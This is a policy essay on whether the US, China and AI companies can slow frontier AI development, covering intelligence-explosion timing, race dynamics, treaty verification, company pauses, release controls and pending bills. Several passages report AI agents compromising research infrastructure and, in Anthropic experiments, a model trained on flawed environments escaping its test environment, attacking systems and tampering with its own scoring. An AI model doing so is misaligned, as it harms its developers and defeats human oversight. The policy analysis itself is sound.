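An intelligence explosion would be too fast for ordinary legislation, but governments have faster tools, such as the order that restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. An explosion driven by software would run on existing chips, many of them in large data centres that officials could find. But within weeks, officials would have to know that it had started, have the legal power to stop it and be prepared to use that power.

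Chan and colleagues therefore prioritize gathering information. They say current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. They suggest standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how people oversee the systems. Independent auditors could also work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

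They also want governments to develop ways to slow automated research, such as conditions on further deployment, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and procedures for pausing particular work in a data centre. Other preparations would take longer, such as building the capacity to make and distribute vaccines, and governments can't wait for an explosion before they start. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

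*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) proposes that Congress question AI executives under oath, that a government agency run its own test of how long a task AI can complete, and that the United States fund research on verifying treaties. Field argues that little would be lost by preparing this way if no intelligence explosion came. That is true of these three measures, but a strict limit on research could delay medical advances. Chan and colleagues add that a government could misuse the power to slow research by holding back every company except one it favoured.

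The case for preparing early is therefore stronger for reporting requirements and emergency powers than for fixed limits. A legislature can require reports and let an agency order a pause without knowing when an intelligence explosion will come or which test score will signal it. Some rules would also slow companies more as AI development sped up. Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. At today's pace, that would be a short delay, but in the fastest row of the table, it would be longer than every doubling from the fifth onwards.

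## Does competition rule out a slowdown?

The usual objection to a waiting period, as to most kinds of restraint, is that rivals would carry on. A company that slows down alone loses ground to other companies, and a country that slows down its companies loses ground to other countries. This is a good reason to expect few to slow down alone, but a weaker reason to think rivals can't slow down together. To conclude that the United States and China can't do so, one must also assume four things: China would refuse, America would lose its lead after even a short delay, the lead decides the outcome, and neither country could check what the other was doing. The last of these is the most serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, and the first is largely untested.

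### Companies have a government above them

People inside the AI companies apply the race argument to their own companies. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to Axios, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. If the race argument is right, holding Astra back would have achieved little, because competitors would have kept releasing their own models.

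American companies, however, have a government that can impose the same rule on all of them. A carmaker that fitted expensive exhaust filters on its own would lose sales to cheaper rivals, but not if the law required every carmaker to fit them.

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, set out what a slowdown among companies would require. The companies would have to agree on what counts as a slower pace, which could mean a limit on capability, compute, or the share of resources used to build new models. They would need outside evaluators to check compliance. The government would then have to turn the agreement into law because, according to Leicht, almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to join. Some people also think the president could use competition law to stop companies from agreeing among themselves. Atlantic Council's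 *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the voluntary accord of September needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Competition among American companies is therefore an argument for legislation. Competition counts against slowing down only if foreign companies would then take the lead, which is why politicians in Washington talk mostly about China.

### What American leaders say

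At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart on 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of pausing AI development: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. He had already called China getting ahead the biggest risk in June, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

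President Trump spoke five days after Bessent and one day after Amodei called for a slower pace. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also said all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT".

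Bessent's argument would no longer apply if China paused, but Trump's still would, because someone who thinks the winner takes everything should keep going even if the other side stops. Which argument makes sense depends on how dangerous the technology is.

### How fear changes the game

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or slow down. Racing moves a country from level to ahead if its rival slows down, or from behind to level if its rival races. Suppose also that the chance of AI causing a disaster for both countries is zero if neither races, 10 percent if one does and 15 percent if both do. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to assume that the second racer adds less danger than the first, since the first might cause the disaster anyway.

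If the rival has slowed down, racing gains one place but adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, so it is worth it only if a disaster would be less than 10 times as bad as losing a place. If the rival is already racing, joining in adds only 5 points, so it is worth it if a disaster would be less than 20 times as bad.

| How bad a disaster would be, compared with losing one place | Best choice if the rival slows down | Best choice if the rival races |
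|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 times as bad | Race | Race |
| 10 to 20 times as bad | Slow down | Race |
| More than 20 times as bad | Slow down | Slow down |

The top row is the prisoner's dilemma again, in which a promise to stop is worthless unless somebody enforces it. In the middle row, which game theorists call a stag hunt or assurance game, neither country wants to cheat on a rival that has really slowed down, so reliable information about the rival may be enough to sustain a slowdown. In the bottom row, a country should slow down whatever its rival does.

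Trump's remarks fit the top row, and Bessent's fit the middle one. Someone who thinks a disaster would mean human extinction would put the loss far above 20 places, and so would find the race argument unconvincing.

The example assumes that both countries see the danger the same way. If only one is frightened, it may slow down while the other races ahead. The example also assumes that another racer always adds to the danger. A government that believes its own companies are more careful than its rival's may think that racing makes a disaster less likely, so even great fear won't make it stop. The conclusion changes only if both governments fear the technology in their own hands as well as in the other's.

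### Would China refuse?

China's public position is more complicated than Bessent suggests. After Trump visited China in May, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together to develop and govern AI, according to the Chinese news site Guancha.

Guo was much less receptive to the American calls for a slowdown in September. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Guo as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance. Leicht and Singer take this as a rejection of slowing down, motivated partly by opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. Singer thinks this position may well change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

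Qi also interviewed three Chinese experts, all suspicious. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies want a slowdown because Chinese models have improved so fast, and that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for investors' interests. Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade, criticised Americans for assuming that a rival who gets ahead will push them down, and called for coordination among major economies. These interviews are a poor guide to what Chinese AI researchers think, because none of the three is an AI safety researcher and Qi's newspaper, the *Global Times*, is state-run.

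Their suspicion has some basis, though. In the same essay where he called for a slower pace, Amodei urged the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China and crack down on Chinese companies that copy American models by distillation. From Beijing, that looks like a plan to preserve the American lead.

A country's lead in a technology may persuade a rival to negotiate, but the rival has little reason to sign an agreement that makes the lead permanent. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet government refused, partly because it would have had to stop its own programme first. The two countries agreed to limit their strategic missiles only in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. According to Guancha, however, Bessent said in June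 that China was willing to talk because America was ahead in AI, and that America therefore had to stay ahead.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American text describes a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese text an "AI" dialogue. The difference means little, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

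When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI on the same trip, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes between the two countries over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

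On 16 October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's October report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The proposal shows that the Chinese government is willing to restrict its AI companies for strategic reasons, although the controls would limit who gets the technology rather than how fast the companies develop it.

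None of the measures the US and China have agreed on limits the pace of AI development. Xi has asked for coordination on safety, which would require China to give up much less than slowing down would, and he may not intend to go further. Bessent could therefore be right that China won't pause. Nobody will know until one government offers the other a mutual slowdown that both can verify.

### What would a wait of 60 to 90 days cost?

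Rough estimates of the lead's size can help test the claim that a short delay forfeits it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

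Suppose, as the worst case for Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, that American companies made no progress during each wait while Chinese companies continued at their usual speed, and that these gaps measured the American lead.

| | Lead now | After 60 days | After 90 days | After two waits of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | 3 months | 1 month | None | China leads by 3 months |
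| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 4–5 months | 3–4 months | 0–1 month |

Even on these assumptions, the United States could wait 60 days once and keep its overall lead. A 90-day wait would use up that lead, and repeated waits would put China ahead.

The worst case overstates the delay, because companies could continue their research with older models during the wait. Lifland accounts for this and estimates a delay of two to five months, depending on the milestone, so a three-month lead might or might not cover it. Chinese companies might also slow down if American ones stopped releasing better models, because followers learn by copying.

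The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, so the real American lead could be longer than three months. But Chinese companies could also be keeping their best models private, which would make the lead shorter. The gap between open and closed models is also different from the gap between China and America. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model was about six months behind, twice as far as the best Chinese one.

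Qi also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7 percent. Converting a gap in test scores into a lead in months requires knowing how quickly scores are rising, and the gap may look small only because both models are near the maximum score.

A country with a lead can also risk some of it to attempt cooperation. If the United States had a three-month lead, paused, and needed 30 days to find out whether China had paused too, it would risk about a third of its lead, and could resume if China had not. With no lead, the same pause would put it behind if China carried on. Three months is far too short to negotiate a treaty, though, so such a pause could only test whether China was willing to stop.

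### Does the lead decide the outcome?

Many of the academics and officials who met at the University of Pennsylvania in October 2025 criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined, according to Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*. They said that its timelines kept shifting and that it was unclear what victory would mean. This contradicts Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", which assumes that there is something definite to win. America led in frontier models, computing power and investment, while China led in putting AI to use across its economy and government. Participants thought the advantage would probably go to the country that used AI best. They also expected nuclear deterrence to survive, because AI was unlikely to remove a country's ability to strike back after an attack.

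If they are right, a few months' delay at the frontier matters little, since hospitals, factories and armies take years to adopt new technology.

However, the conference took place before most of the speed-up of 2026, and its participants expected AGI to emerge gradually. An intelligence explosion would make a short lead much more valuable. On Chan and colleagues' fastest assumptions, AI software would improve about 1.6-fold in the first three months after AI took over all AI research, but roughly 14-fold in the last three of the 17 months they consider. A rival that stayed three months behind would have slightly worse software at first and much worse software by the end. It is unclear how long such a lead would last, because a rival could still steal the model, and physical limits would eventually slow the leader down.

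The race argument is therefore strongest if an intelligence explosion is coming, but that is also when the leading developers would have the least time to check that their systems were safe. A country that reached superintelligence first would gain nothing from its lead if it then lost control of the system.

### What the START treaties let rivals inspect

Mutual restraint requires each side to be able to check the other, and the best precedent is nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in 1991. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

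Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, with their locations. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. They could also use radiation detectors to check the host's claim that an object was non-nuclear. START I went further in some ways, letting American inspectors stay permanently outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and requiring both sides to share data from missile test flights. Both treaties banned interference with the satellites that each country used to watch the other.

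None of this made cheating impossible. In the late 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze described the standard for verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A country that hid 50 extra warheads would have exceeded the New START limit by about 3 percent, which would hardly have changed the military balance.

The New START inspection system also depended on political relations. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Still, for many years two governments with thousands of warheads aimed at each other let each other's inspectors count them.

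### Is AI easier or harder to check?

After the September calls for a slowdown, one expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Singer called the science of verification "nascent" and said it was not yet clear what was technically possible or which tools would be most useful.

How hard it would be to verify an agreement between the United States and China depends on its terms. Inspectors could confirm fairly easily that a large data centre was switched off, but checking a training threshold would require monitoring tools that are still unfinished. Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to check, because a company could show inspectors that it had started no new training run while its researchers secretly used the new model to design the next one. To detect that, inspectors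 would need to see logs and internal messages. Amodei's embedded evaluators might get that access at an American company, but it is hard to imagine either government giving it to the other's inspectors.

Limits on AI may be easier to verify than limits on nuclear weapons in some ways. Satellites can see the huge data centres that frontier training needs. Because warheads are small and hard to find, START's negotiators also counted missiles and launchers, which are larger. An AI treaty could likewise count chips and data centres instead of trying to find every model.

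On balance, limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. A trained model, unlike a missile, can be copied in an afternoon. The chips that train a dangerous model are also used by hospitals and banks, so inspectors would find legal uses for them almost everywhere. Inspectors who learned how a company trains its models could leak secrets worth billions of dollars. Arms inspectors could count warheads under covers that hid their design, but nobody has yet built an equivalent for training runs. The margin for error is also much smaller. Fifty hidden warheads would have made little difference against a limit of 1,550, but one hidden training run could produce the most capable model in the world.

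Nitze's standard requires that a country be able to detect cheating in time to respond. Early in a slowdown, a country with a three-month lead might meet that standard even with slow and imperfect inspections. During an intelligence explosion, software might double in quality every few weeks, so inspectors who took a month to notice a violation would be too late. The two countries therefore have a better chance of verifying a slowdown that starts before AI research is largely automated.

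China and the United States have moved slowly toward an agreement so far. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judges global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. The warning channel agreed in September could help the two governments respond to one, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and took another nine years to agree on their first limits on strategic missiles. At the same pace, the September agreement would lead to limits on AI in 2035.

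## Have governments and companies changed the course of frontier AI so far?

Governments and companies can still affect frontier AI without waiting for an international agreement, and in 2026 they did so several times. The US government kept finished models from users, two leading American companies interrupted training, and a Chinese company made its new model worse at hacking. But most of these actions changed when people could use a model, usually by a few weeks. There is much less evidence that anyone has slowed the growth of AI capabilities.

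### Pauses in training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but developers carried on. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company. The letter had no means of enforcement and no government tried to order a pause, so its failure doesn't show that a pause was impossible.

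The interruptions of 2026 followed an accident. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with heavy restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models were aligned, and gave no start date. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this was the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because of concerns about hacking.

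Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* for the companies' steps. But OpenAI had shut down its training service eight days before the letter came out, so the breach better explains at least the first steps.

The pause did little to delay GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Astra was not yet out on 20 July, so OpenAI's entire response to the breach can have delayed it by at most six and a half weeks.

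OpenAI has also published rare evidence of what happens inside a company when it restricts one model. On 7 August it found signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and from then on it ran the model only in more secure environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent over the following week. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

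Researchers had switched to other models. That isn't a problem if the aim was to hold back the most dangerous model, but the restriction would have done almost nothing to slow the company's research overall. The figures cover one week at one company, so they can't show whether a longer or broader restriction would be as easy to work around.

The new monitoring may matter for longer than the pause, because it will keep using computing power for as long as OpenAI leaves it on. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

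Anthropic also stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models broke into real systems during tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These environments are simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still paused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of both companies that "neither is stopping".

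### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Six months before that pause, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its own commitment to pause with more flexible plans. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

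Competition was only part of the reason. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. No single company could put in place some of the safeguards the policy would eventually have required. A RAND report had called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

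The policy had already changed some things by then. To comply with it, Anthropic built the filters against weapons-related content that it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and California, New York and the EU later began to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in this account because it reflects well on the company, but GovAI also says that such company policies served as a foundation for those laws. The laws require developers to have a plan and publish it, but they do not include the promise to stop.

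Anthropic's pause in August shows that a company can stop some of its training without having promised to. But outsiders can't predict when it will stop, and they have no promise to cite if it doesn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### What goes into a model

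A more direct way to change a model is to change its training material. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that month, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking.

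This effect is modest, but it changes what the model can do and, unlike a delayed release, has no end date. Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, so every copy now in circulation lacks the same training. However, anyone with suitable data can train an open-weight model further and may be able to restore what Moonshot left out.

Training material also affects what a model tends to do. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and checked them. It found faults in more than 10 percent, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and put the faulty ones back only after fixing them.

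Anthropic then tested what such faults can do by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better.

The experiment is good evidence that developers can still steer frontier AI, because it compares a model with and without the bad training. However, it took place in simulations that the company designed, and careful checking did not prevent the real incidents of the summer. Anthropic suspects that faults its reviewers missed contributed to those incidents.

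### Release

The US government has mostly acted at the point of a model's release, and its policy changed quickly. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws, part of what Morrison Foerster (2025) called a preference for a "lighter-touch" approach. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. A clause in that order ruled out any mandatory licence.

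Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, and they were unavailable to the public until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

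The government delayed public use of the two Anthropic models by 19 days and of GPT-5.6 by 12. All three models were already finished, so the restrictions affected who could use them but not their capabilities. Companies may design later models differently to avoid similar restrictions, but that effect would be hard to detect.

The lasting change may be that companies now expect to need government approval. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. He reasons that after the government forced one company to withdraw its best models, its rival OpenAI was unlikely to refuse a request two weeks later. This is a persuasive account of OpenAI's decision, but no company has yet tested the system by refusing.

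If one did, the government's legal position would be uncertain. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system unless a law authorised it. Export controls do rest on a law, but they are a poor substitute for a licence because they regulate foreigners' access to a model, not its safety.

The system is also hard to judge because the administration has kept the framework secret since finishing it in August. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share those models with other governments. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result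 an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

Secrecy makes abuse easier. Conner points out that an administration could give its own party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the opposition. The free-market James Madison Institute had already warned that any such choke point would become a tool of political power. There is good reason to take this worry seriously when people with such different politics share it. Still, within weeks the government went from promising not to license models to controlling their release, which is strong evidence that it already had the power to act and lacked only the will.

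### Who can see inside

Controls on release don't cover what a model does while its developer is still training or testing it, and the incidents of summer 2026 happened during that period. Outsiders used to see very little of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, has examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. Other leading companies joined in May 2026, but all the companies take part voluntarily.

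Two companies have since given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

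These evaluators can see much more than earlier ones could, but they can't order a company to change anything. Their influence depends on others acting on what they publish, and Anthropic has already redacted key evidence from METR's October assessment. The arrangements are also only weeks old, and the companies have no legal duty to continue them.

More companies may soon have auditors. Six of them, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House's voluntary accord in September. On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force set the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year, and that the two sides set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech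 Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups had argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for compulsory, independent audits.

The EU already has binding powers. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and, under Article 93, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Forecasting Research Institute panelists had named Article 93 as the earliest plausible trigger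 for a government restriction.

European governments and companies have also pressed for looser rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, by up to 16 months. The proposal did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so it mainly affected how businesses use AI and much less how developers build frontier models. The more serious doubt is how far those powers reach, since a developer can avoid them by not offering a model in Europe, although it then loses European customers. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to show whether it would use them against a major American company.

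### The bills before Congress

The United States still has no comparable federal law. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House. By December, members of Congress had proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

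| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

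The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal control over releases into law. The SAFE AI Act would go further by also covering models that companies use only internally and letting CAISI limit the growth of capabilities or the resources that go into new models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The proposal comes closer to controlling the pace of development than anything else American officials have done or proposed so far.

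Its timetable is a serious weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured this autumn, it would double five times by then. Models that can now do tasks that take a person a working week would be able to do tasks that take more than seven months. The emergency power makes the wait less dangerous, but officials would have to decide when to use it without most of the testing system meant to inform that decision.

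None of the bills will become law quickly. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will have more power in the new Congress, but President Trump can veto bills, and only one Republican has backed the SAFE AI Act.

Political opinion has still changed a lot in six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws.

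### Was the window too small?

A burst of political interest in AI followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and many organisations tried to pass laws against the dangers of frontier AI. In December 2024, the policy analyst Anton Leicht concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that "the policy window was too small for the ambitions thrown at it". California's SB 1047 had failed and left behind an organised opposition, President Biden's executive order was in danger, and the EU had used a lot of political capital to pass its AI Act. Leicht doubted that this work had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

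Leicht thought campaigners had asked for too much too early, because rules against future dangers impose costs at once and bring no visible benefit for years. Warnings about AI-designed pathogens had also damaged campaigners' credibility when early evidence suggested that the risk was still limited. He thought they should have focused on building expert institutions and waited for the dangers to become tangible before pushing for binding rules. He admitted that this advice is less persuasive if dangerous capabilities could arrive without warning.

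Two years later, some of his judgement looks right. Trump did rescind Biden's order, but the US AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, CAISI, and the SAFE AI Act would put it in charge. But having an institution was not enough. Khan said that when the administration began to restrict models in June, it had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed.

Leicht was too pessimistic about the opposition. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder disclosure law. Earlier warnings also didn't stop politicians from listening when AI agents actually broke into other companies' computers. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by September 2026 senators from both parties were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety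 first’ approach* that the policy window "feels wide open", but warned that a weak law like the one Anthropic had drafted could close it by preventing a stronger one.

A policy window in this sense is a period of political attention, and the events of 2026 show that one can reopen after it closes. But missing the window in 2023 meant losing the chance to impose conditions by law before anyone had built a model able to break into companies by itself. The next important date is the middle of 2027, because a bill with an 18-month delay must pass by then for most of its measures to be in force by the end of 2028.

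## How should one act without knowing whether it is too late?

A member of Congress deciding whether to support one of those bills can't first find out whether there is still time to restrain frontier AI, and time may run out while they wait for an answer. This uncertainty favours taking small steps early, if a government can undo them later, but it gives much weaker support to large or permanent ones. An even chance that it is already too late roughly halves the expected benefit of the small, early steps, but many are still worth taking.

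### Why the answer may come only afterwards

To say it is "too late" to restrain AI is to predict that an attempt would fail. If governments succeed, the prediction was wrong. If they fail, they may have started too late or tried too weakly. If nobody tries, the prediction remains untested. If AI never causes a catastrophe, people can still disagree about whether restraint was needed.

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes in which pollution feeds algae and drives out trout. After a town starts treating its sewage, the trout may take many years to recover, or never recover because another fish has taken their place. The town has to decide whether to build a treatment plant without knowing whether the trout would recover. If they are already past saving, the plant won't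 bring them back, but if the lake is close to its limit, the town has to build now to save them.

Fisher and Hanemann call a period "critical" if failing to act during it means that acting later could never be worthwhile. Whether a period is critical depends on values as well as biology, since a town that cares little about trout may have no deadline for saving them. They also suggest studying whether changes in algae could give early warning of changes in fish. Barnett found no reliable early warning for AI, so governments have to work with rough probabilities.

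### Paying to keep a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The classic economics papers on it are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

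Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a valley is worth 10, while preserving it will turn out to be worth either 18 or nothing, with equal odds. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages will develop the valley. A planner who waits to learn the value of preservation will preserve the valley if that value is 18 and develop it otherwise, for an average of 14. Waiting is therefore worth up to 4 more than developing right away.

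Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) apply this reasoning to new technologies in *Technology Speed Limits*. A society that holds back now can still halt later if it learns that the technology is too dangerous, but no society can undo what it has already built.

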